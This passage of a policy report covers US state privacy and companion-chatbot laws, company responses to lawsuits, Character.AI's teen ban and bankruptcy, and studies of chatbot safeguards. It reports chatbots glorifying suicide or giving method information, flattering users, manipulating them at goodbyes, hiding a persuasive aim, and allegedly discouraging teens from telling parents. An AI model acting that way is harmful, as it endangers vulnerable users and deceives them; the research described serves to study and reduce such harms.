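Whether an opt-out works also depends on what users have to do. O'Connor and colleagues built a news website and watched how 4,357 Californians used different versions of the opt-out. People who saw only a link were much less likely to opt out than those who saw a banner, and having to fill in a form deterred more people. Among the popular sites that offered an opt-out, only 18 used a banner. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) describes a Consumer Reports study of 216 data brokers in which 14% of the volunteers could not complete the opt-out process.

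The parental controls in California's SB 1119 carry a similar risk, since a company can comply with the text while making a control hard to find. The law's default time limits avoid this risk because they apply unless a parent acts.

### What the patchwork costs

Opponents of state privacy laws often cite an estimate that 50 such laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, at least $200 billion of it for small businesses. The estimate covers costs to businesses outside the state that passed each law. It comes from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose listed supporters have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) cited the estimate in a letter to legislators in Maine, which was considering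 a privacy bill and still has no comprehensive privacy law.

ITIF's assumptions make its estimate a poor guide to what has happened, although its funding doesn't make the number wrong. The estimate assumes a law in every state, but 26 states have none. It averages $2 billion a year for each law, yet a company that already complies in Virginia has little left to do when Alabama passes nearly the same text. The total also includes indirect costs to the economy as well as the direct costs of compliance. A strong federal law would impose many of those costs too, so they come from having privacy rules at all, not from differences between states. The estimate also doesn't subtract any benefit to consumers.

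The claims about small firms have similar problems. The Connected Commerce Council, an advocacy group, calls compliance a "$50,000 problem" for small businesses. The same amount appears in a 2019 assessment for California's attorney general, but as the initial cost of complying with one state's law, the CCPA, for a firm with fewer than 20 employees. The assessment reached its total of up to $55 billion by assuming that most small firms in California would have to comply, but the law's thresholds probably exempt the great majority. Van Nortwick and Wilson estimated that 95% of the sites for which they had visitor data fell below the visitor threshold, though the law could still cover some of them because of their revenue.

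Small firms' behaviour is better evidence than either estimate. Tran and colleagues found an opt-out link on 190 of 360 commercial sites with revenue below $25 million, most of which probably didn't need one. If adding the link had cost anything like $50,000, few would have done so. Some may have added it because they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. Van Nortwick and Wilson found it hard to tell which sites the law covered, even with purchased data on visitors. That uncertainty burdens small companies, and a patchwork makes it worse because each state sets its own thresholds. Legislators could reduce it, without weakening anyone's rights, by agreeing on common thresholds.

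### Why the federal bills stalled

Congress came closest to a national law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have replaced most state privacy laws, except Illinois's biometric law, and would have let individuals sue after a two-year delay. Consumer Watchdog (2022), a Californian advocacy group, warned that Congress would sacrifice the state's protections for a weaker federal law. California's legislators can't weaken the 2020 revision of their privacy law without the voters' consent, but a federal law could override it. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, shared the group's concern and did not bring the bill to a floor vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

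In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, proposed a compromise called the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Businesses would get a single national law in place of most state ones, and consumers would get limits on data collection and a broader right to sue. House Republican leaders opposed letting consumers sue, and many civil rights groups withdrew their support when a later draft dropped the bill's rules against discrimination. The committee cancelled its vote in June 2024, and the bill went no further.

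The next major attempt, the SECURE Data Act, dropped that exchange. The Republican bill, which had a House hearing on June 3, 2026, would replace the states' laws with one national standard. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that its backers presented it as a sensible extension of the nearly two dozen laws already in force. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that "the model is proven". The privacy group EPIC testified that weak rules combined with broad preemption would be "worse than no federal data privacy law at all".

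The spread of Virginia's model has changed what a federal law would probably contain. In 2022 and 2024, the sponsors of federal bills offered consumers more protection than most states did in return for overriding California's law. By 2026, supporters of a weaker bill could cite about twenty states as evidence that the country had already agreed on its approach. Such a law might change little for people in Alabama, but those in California or Maryland could lose much of their current protection.

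Later in June, House negotiators agreed on a children's internet safety bill that included some privacy and data-broker provisions. They planned revisions to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. The US still had no general federal privacy law in November, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

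### Which provisions became national

The state laws converged, mostly on Virginia's text rather than California's. Companies then extended the cheap, visible parts beyond the states that required them. Most sites that built an opt-out link showed it everywhere, and California's browser requirement will probably spread the same way. The industry's consent strings have also become partly national. The newest type can hold a separate section for each state, but of the 1,094 that Aziz and Wilson collected, 490 contained only a section for the United States as a whole, and 232 contained only one for California.

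State-by-state compliance was more common for rights that reduce a company's income. Walmart and Lumen are only two examples, and nobody has tested on a large scale whether companies honour opt-outs from people in states without that right. But a company has little reason to give up advertising revenue in Illinois because of a California law, which is evidently why some large sites hid their opt-out links outside California. Illinois's biometric law is the main exception, since the threat of private lawsuits made face recognition so expensive that Facebook abandoned it everywhere.

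This pattern supports the earlier expectation that chatbot companies will extend labels and crisis referrals to every state, but not daily time limits. State legislators took years to settle on a model for privacy laws and have not yet settled on one for chatbots. Companies would accept Connecticut's reliance on industry standards much more easily than New York's list of banned features, so the choice between such models may matter more to a child in Alabama than anything California does. A strict law would not be enough on its own. Five years after the CCPA took effect, about half of the sites that Aziz and Wilson could check still failed to record an opt-out that the law required them to honour.

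## How have chatbot companies responded so far?

The largest chatbot companies have changed how they treat minors several times since late 2024, and none of the changes they announced was limited to certain states. Most of the changes came before any companion-chatbot law was in force, so the companies were probably not just applying the strictest state's law nationwide, even though the pattern looks like that. Lawsuits explain several of the changes better than statutes do.

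### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

In October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, and limit them to two hours a day until then. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

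Character.AI said it had banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots because of news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects them, "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism noted that the announcement left out the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research. Leaving out the lawsuits proves little, because a defendant has good reason not to connect a safety measure with the harm that plaintiffs allege. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) and *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) both linked the ban to lawsuits and political pressure. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a federal bill to keep minors off companion chatbots.

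No state law required the ban. SB 243, which Newsom had signed 16 days earlier, lets minors use companion chatbots, and he had vetoed AB 1064, which might have barred them from doing so. The ban also applied in Australia, according to that country's online safety regulator. California's rules alone would not have given the company a reason to extend it there.

The earlier cost comparison, in which a company confines an expensive rule to the states that require it, does not apply here because families can sue for wrongful death in every state. Sewell Setzer lived in Florida and Juliana Peralta in Colorado, and a Texas family had also sued Character.AI. If the company had protected only Californian children, the next such suit could have come from any of the other 49 states. Pressure from general liability law therefore tends to produce national changes, even expensive ones.

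Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else". The other large companies kept serving teenagers but added controls.

### What the other companies changed

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed safety changes at six companies. The table below shows those that have dates, along with OpenAI's changes in 2026.

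| Announced | Change | What had just happened | Did a companion-chatbot law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 19, 2025 | xAI: a children's mode for its chatbot Grok, with content filters and a PIN | Unclear | No |
| Sept 2, 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls, with alerts when a teenager is in acute distress | The Raine family had sued a week earlier | No |
| Oct 17, 2025 | Meta: chat summaries for parents, limits on topics and characters, daily time limits | Reports on Meta's internal rules; questions from the FTC | No |
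| Oct 29, 2025 | Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Several family lawsuits; SB 243 signed | No |
| By Aug 2026 | OpenAI: age prediction, and written rules for how its models treat minors | More lawsuits; SB 243 in force | No |
| Aug 18, 2026 | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | SB 1119 two weeks from its final vote | In part |

The committee also credits Google with stricter content rules for teenagers who use Gemini, and Snap with tools that let parents restrict its chatbot, My AI.

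OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive alerts. These controls work only if a parent sets them up, but OpenAI's age prediction system also estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies some protections automatically. ChatGPT for Teens extends this approach. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's head of global policy says users can't turn off the product's basic protections, which include tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex. OpenAI's written rules also bar the chatbot from romance with minors, from encouraging emotional dependence and from claiming to be human.

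If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, SB 243 already required parts of the teen version in California, such as reminders to take a break. The other parts went beyond what the law required at the time, and OpenAI did not limit them to Californians.

SB 1119 will require more of companies from July 2027. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) described quiet hours, study hours and break reminders, but no default time limits like the law's. OpenAI also defended memory for users aged 13 to 17, saying it helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. SB 1119 requires memory to be off for children under 16 unless a parent turns it on, so OpenAI will probably have to change the teen version, at least in California. Anyone can then check whether a 14-year-old in Ohio gets the same default, which will be a much better test of whether companies apply the strictest state's rules nationwide than any change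 so far.

Character.AI is the only dedicated companion app on the committee's list. Replika, Nomi and Chai received the letter that 42 attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025, but the committee credits none of them with a change. Its staff may have looked only at the largest companies. Still, a small app attracts less press attention and has less money for plaintiffs to win, so it has less reason to act before a law requires it to.

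Replika's clearest penalty came from Italy, where the data protection authority fined it €5 million over failings that included inadequate age checks, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. In February 2023 the same authority had ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. A regulator can thus force a companion app to treat users in one place differently.

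No large company has publicly withdrawn a companion chatbot from a US state over these laws. This is weak evidence that companies will avoid making different versions for different states, because they have had little reason to make them yet. New York's and California's first laws both require three-hour reminders and crisis referrals, so one inexpensive version satisfies both. A company could also vary its settings by state without telling anyone, as some websites did with their opt-out links. Researchers could check for this by opening test accounts in several states.

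### Which pressure worked?

The first companion-chatbot law took effect in New York on November 5, 2025. xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had already announced the 2025 changes in the table, so they were not responding to a law in force, but they may have been responding to laws in preparation. California's legislators spent much of 2025 debating SB 243 and AB 1064, and a company might have hoped that parental controls would weaken the case for the stricter bill.

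Slightly earlier, on September 11, 2025, a federal agency, the FTC, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, which can end in a report without any enforcement. The seven included all six companies on the California committee's list, with Google's parent, Alphabet, answering for Google. But xAI and OpenAI had announced their changes before the orders went out, so the inquiry could only have influenced changes announced later. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators, which could have been the FTC, states already investigating the company, or both.

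The attorneys general sent their letter later still, on December 9, asking 13 companies for 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, independent audits, a public log of incidents and a warning that stays on the screen. The letter had no legal force, but the attorneys general can sue. OpenAI's teen version and SB 1119 each meet a few of the requests, so the letter may have influenced legislators as much as companies.

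Of the possible causes, the lawsuits best match the dates of the companies' changes. Character.AI announced changes on the day of the Garcia suit, and OpenAI did so within about a week of the Raine suit. This timing doesn't prove that the suits caused the changes, since a company can't build parental controls in a week and OpenAI must have begun work earlier. The suits more plausibly determined when the companies announced the changes, and perhaps how far the changes went. Meta was more likely responding to reports about its internal rules on chats with children.

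The January 2026 settlements changed company behavior less than the lawsuits had. Character.AI had already closed open-ended chat to minors, and because the terms are undisclosed, other companies can't learn from them what conduct would keep them out of court. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

### A protection that a buyer could undo

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. According to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the causes were high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

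Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. They were concerned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for.

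By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale would transfer the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). So a year after the ban, about a tenth of the accounts were still registered to minors. Some of these accounts may be unused, and teenagers kept access to other parts of the app, so the figure doesn't show that the ban failed. It also leaves out children who registered as adults.

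Character.AI's bankruptcy auction ended in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bidding for the app, its models and its brand with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that the sale still faces a court hearing in December. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, backs the bidder. Character.AI said in a press release that the new owner was committed to its safety standards, but that statement does not bind the buyer.

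The judge could attach conditions to the sale. Without such conditions, no companion-chatbot law would forbid the new owner outright from reopening the chats to minors. From January 2027, the owner would have to follow the rules in Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and New York for users in those states, and New York's rules would prohibit much of what drew teenagers to the characters. Texas and Florida have no companion-chatbot law, so teenagers there could get the old product back. The ban on minors protected children in more places than any statute has, but it may last little more than a year.

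### Eight states sue under older laws

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and coach people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

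The attorneys general in all eight suits rely on general consumer-protection statutes, which forbid companies to deceive customers, rather than on companion-chatbot laws. Five of the states have no companion-chatbot law, and the laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska don't take effect until 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the core claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes the same reliance on older laws in AI enforcement generally.

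These laws have already produced large awards. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered $567 million in further relief. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion, which resolved claims by nearly every state and required stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those cases concerned social media, but attorneys general could negotiate a similar settlement with OpenAI. It could set rules for ChatGPT in most of the country without any new statute, which would be another route to a national standard.

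The settlement would bind only Meta. After settling, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, much as Vogel's theory predicts for a firm that bears costs its rivals don't. OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying it wants policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

A company can also avoid a deception claim by promising less, since the claim penalises the gap between what the company promises and what its product does. A direct rule, such as New York's ban on unsafe features, applies whatever OpenAI says in its advertising.

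Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia followed in September after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. New York is also leading a 42-state investigation into OpenAI's product safety and privacy practices, according to Platformer. No attorney general appears to have brought a case under a companion-chatbot law, although New York's has been able to for more than a year. Families can sue under SB 243, and such a claim might get little notice in a longer complaint. The companies have therefore had to guess how strictly anyone will enforce these laws.

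### OpenAI's change of position in California

In 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, which Newsom then vetoed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI next backed a ballot measure that competed with one from Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor. On January 9, 2026, the two organisations merged their proposals. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure would have required age assurance, parental controls, yearly risk assessments and independent audits, with enforcement by the attorney general. It would also have barred chatbots from simulating romance with minors or making them emotionally dependent.

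OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the partnership would help the company build trust, which he called important for its "societal license to be able to operate". Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, objected to putting the rules in the state constitution, where legislators would find them hard to revise. In March a coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, a critic of the measure, found "numerous loopholes" in it and serious limits on enforcement.

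After the sponsors halted the measure, legislators used its framework in SB 1119. On August 28, 2026, three days before that bill's final passage, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of it, and legislators amended it to narrow when families could sue. Politico reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to speak with Newsom that week. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* adds that it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments, and that a person familiar with the matter denied the two had spoken directly.

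OpenAI presents its support for the bill as consistent with what it already does. O'Leary wrote that, without federal action, California could "set a strong standard for youth AI safety". The bill's sponsors also hoped it would have national influence. In *A Victory for Children*, a statement from his office, Senator Steve Padilla called the bill a potential "national blueprint". It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

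Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described state laws less favorably. Testifying for a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI wants a few states to agree on a text that Congress can then adopt. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism" and that the company is expanding its state policy team. Nair's analysis is a weaker source than OpenAI's own letters, but it agrees with them.

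Critics think OpenAI was trying to shape a rule it could live with, and the history of the bills partly supports them. OpenAI opposed a test that few chatbots could have passed, then endorsed a law that mostly requires reasonable measures. The final text also preserved more of ChatGPT's memory than the July version would have, and dropped punitive damages. But the law OpenAI endorsed covers its main product, while NPR found other companies seeking exemptions. OpenAI also endorsed age checks and the independent audits that the trade group TechNet opposed. It may have wanted a law it could tolerate and still have accepted one that protects children better than no law would.

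Nair also claims that OpenAI wants rules only large companies can afford. Her evidence doesn't support this very well, because she also reports that OpenAI wants federal safety rules to exempt startups. SB 1119's time limits support her claim better. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so a two-hour limit would hardly affect most of them, but it would hurt a companion app whose users chat all evening. Some teenagers may still use ChatGPT far more than the average, however, and the limit is meant to protect these heavy users.

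OpenAI will find New York's law harder to accept as a national model, because its 12-hour limit on using personal disclosures conflicts with the chatbot memory that the company defended in California. Levy reported that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, OpenAI's former partner on a ballot measure, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

### Can startups afford the rules?

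The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, opposed SB 1119 partly because annual risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. TechNet warned of "substantial costs" and of exposing confidential technical information to auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared the audits to European ones, which they called an expensive and continuous loop. The committee's summary of these objections gives no dollar figure, so readers can't use it to check how large the burden would be.

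The argument about small companies is right in principle, because some compliance costs barely depend on the number of users. If a risk assessment costs $100,000, that is $2.50 per user under 18 for the small app in the earlier example, which has 40,000 such users, and just over one cent for the large assistant, which has 8 million.

Legislators then cut much of the expense by delaying smaller companies' audits until 2032 and dropping the yearly risk assessments. To address TechNet's complaint that SB 1119 duplicated SB 243, they also deleted the older law's duties toward minors.

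Age checks may also cost startups less than they fear. In California's system, parents enter a child's age when they set up a device, and the operating system or app store then sends an age bracket to the app. Apple and Google pay most of the cost of building it. The law's alternative to checking ages is to treat every user as a minor, as Eichen and Leong (2026) describe in *Adam's Law*, and few makers of adult companion apps could accept that.

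TechNet's other main objection was that California was legislating again without evidence on whether SB 243 was working. This was true. SB 243 had been in force for eight months when SB 1119 passed, and the first annual reports on its crisis referrals aren't due until July 2027.

Character.AI's bankruptcy had several possible causes, so it doesn't prove that regulation is ruining startups. The company's filings also describe AI entertainment as costly to develop, and the family lawsuits and state investigations relied on laws much older than SB 243. New York's and California's first chatbot laws mainly required notices and a crisis protocol, which cost little compared with running AI models for 20 million users.

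A small company can avoid most duties toward minors by refusing to serve them, as Character.AI largely did. If many do the same, the rules will mainly reduce teenagers' choices rather than bankrupt companies. Teenagers would move to assistants from the few large companies that can afford a separate version for minors, or to apps that ignore the law.

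## Do the required safeguards protect users?

A company can install every safeguard a state requires without making its users safer, because a chatbot can display the required notice and still behave badly. Researchers have tested some of the safeguards and some of the chatbots that ought to have them. None of these studies measured the effect of a state law, but they suggest which requirements would help if companies followed them.

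### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Every companion-chatbot law requires some notice that the user is talking to a machine. Two large experiments found that such a notice changes very little.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 adults discuss a real dispute of their own with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw a permanent banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how sure they were that they were right, or whether they meant to make amends. Other groups saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. This warning lowered their trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change their view of the dispute. A small benefit remains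 possible.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political position. It moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no label, and by 13.1 points when a card and a banner identified it as AI. The experiment could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so the result wasn't due to people overlooking it. They probably learned nothing new from it, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

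A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that aim. The chatbot's influence fell by about half, to 6.3 points. The state laws require notices about what the chatbot is, but not about what its maker wants from the user. A notice that the company earns more when people keep chatting might work better, but that is a guess. Ibrahim and colleagues tried a somewhat similar warning, about flattery, and it barely affected what people decided.

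Both experiments studied adults in a single short conversation, and neither measured attachment. They are better evidence against the permanent labels that Idaho, Iowa and Connecticut accept than against a message that interrupts a three-hour chat to suggest a break.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, think reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their argument, which they published as an opinion paper in February 2026. They argue that people become attached to chatbots even though they already know the chatbots aren't human. Knowing this may even strengthen the attachment, because people confide more readily in something that won't judge them or gossip, and confiding creates closeness. If a chatbot is an isolated person's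 only source of support, a reminder that it isn't human may deepen their loneliness. In the worst case, the researchers fear, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their final message.

The first half of this argument fits the experiments well. The warning of harm is still a hypothesis, and the two researchers themselves call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them, and, according to MSUToday (2026), of how best to word them. Washington's hourly schedule leaves little room for such judgement, since a reminder could appear minutes after a teenager has written about hurting herself.

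Other researchers still favour reminders. A team at the University of British Columbia studied 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to chatbots. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports the team's view that reminders within the chat could help, because some users find chatbots so convincing that they don't realise the chatbots aren't real. The team did not test this, but children may well be easier to confuse than the adults in the two experiments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a stronger claim from Minnesota's attorney general, that chatbots' human-like design has confused even trained engineers. He was describing products that already carried reminders, so his claim is a poor argument for adding more.

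A label displayed by the app does have one technical advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on the model to disclose that it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested models under various instructions, including some to play a human character or never admit to being AI, and concluded that getting models to disclose this reliably remains a technical challenge. Labels are inexpensive and accurate, so legislators have reason to keep them, but they shouldn't count on them to prevent dependence.

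### Crisis protocols when the danger is plain

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared how companion apps and general assistants respond to suicidal users. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They created six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. A language model played each character for 20 messages. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked the chatbot's replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating hopeless beliefs, and seven kinds of protective behaviour, such as referring the user to a crisis service.

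The team collected 960 conversations between May and July 2026, 120 for each of eight chatbots. Three of the eight were characters on Character.AI.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful acts | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 44–58% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 44–58% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 44–58% |
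| Replika | 76.7% | 44–58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 88% |

When a character had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps made crisis referrals 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. The apps were more dangerous when the character had a plan. In 170 of 240 such conversations (71%), they glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave harmful information about methods. SB 243 already requires operators in California to have a protocol for preventing such content. But the characters lived in Singapore and mixed its languages, so the apps may respond differently to Californians.

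A referral rate is not enough to judge whether a chatbot protects users. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still committed five or more harmful acts in nearly as many. Across the general assistants, Liao and colleagues found only a weak link between recognising a crisis and avoiding harm. A chatbot can display the 988 number, as the laws require, and then agree that life is hopeless. Anyone testing a crisis protocol therefore has to check what the chatbot says after the referral.

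The six experts who checked the marking scheme rated its definitions but didn't check the marks GPT-5.4 gave the conversations. The team acknowledges that a single judge may also favour its own company's models, and GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as GPT-5.4. This makes the order of the two safest assistants uncertain, but is very unlikely to explain a gap between 17% and 85%. A larger uncertainty is what a referral achieves, because a simulated character can't call a crisis line.

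### Distress that builds up in small signs

Most of the crisis duties begin when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. But people often reveal trouble less directly, in passing remarks that mean little on their own.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three community mental health workers in London to test how models respond when remarks spread across a conversation suggest that a user is at risk. They wrote a 21-message conversation in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. They then added five remarks, such as the mild "sorry slow, not sleeping well", that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They wrote each problem at three strengths, making nine scenarios.

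In half of the tests, the user made all five remarks in the last message, and in the other half, the user made one in every fifth message. Two of the workers decided how strong a reply each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. Across more than 7,400 conversations, including some without any remarks for comparison, all six models did worse when the remarks were spread out.

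| Model | Met the workers' standard, remarks together | Met it, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 was one of the two safest chatbots in the Singapore test but tied for last in the London test. A model can respond well to an open crisis and still fail to notice one developing over weeks. The Singapore characters had suicidal thoughts, while the London user never mentioned any.

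The 3% makes GPT-5.5 look worse than it was, because the workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios, and GPT-5.5 made at least a suggestion in 71% of conversations. Peart and colleagues also tested the models through the developer interface, with no added instructions and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The ChatGPT app has further protections, which may catch some of what the model missed. An Anthropic model judged the replies, and Anthropic's two models scored best. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because one researcher marked 80 replies blind and agreed closely with the judge (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

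Peart and colleagues point out this limit in California's and New York's laws. The other states' additions, such as eating disorders in Washington, go only a little further. A teenager who mentions over one afternoon that she is sleeping badly, skipping meals and avoiding her friends might trigger none of these duties. The duties mostly don't cover signs of psychosis or abuse at home.

The laws may widen the gap. A company can write a rule for explicit statements of suicidal intent, test it and defend it in court, but writing a rule for five scattered remarks is much harder. Peart and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that companies differ in how far they want a model to look beyond its assigned task. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

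Legislators shouldn't require operators to catch every user at risk of suicide, because trained staff can't do that either. In a British study cited by Peart and colleagues, staff had judged 88% of the 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services to be at low or no immediate risk at their final contact. A more realistic duty would be to test whether chatbots notice scattered signs of risk and to publish the results. California's SB 1119 comes closest to this, since an operator's risk assessment must name the public benchmarks the operator consulted. Liao and colleagues have released conversations and code that others could use for such tests.

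### Limits on flattery and manipulation

There is better evidence for changing what a chatbot says than for warning people about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, one conversation with a flattering system made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which those assigned a flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

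These effects come from the flattery itself, so reducing flattery should reduce them. That supports the limits on praise in Washington, California and New York. But the studies involved adults, and they don't show how well a company can reduce flattery in a product with millions of users.

Manipulation is easiest to see when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the replies, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). The manipulative replies appealed to guilt, hinted at what the user would miss, or implied that the user couldn't go. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, so competition is no more likely to remove them than to remove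 flattery.

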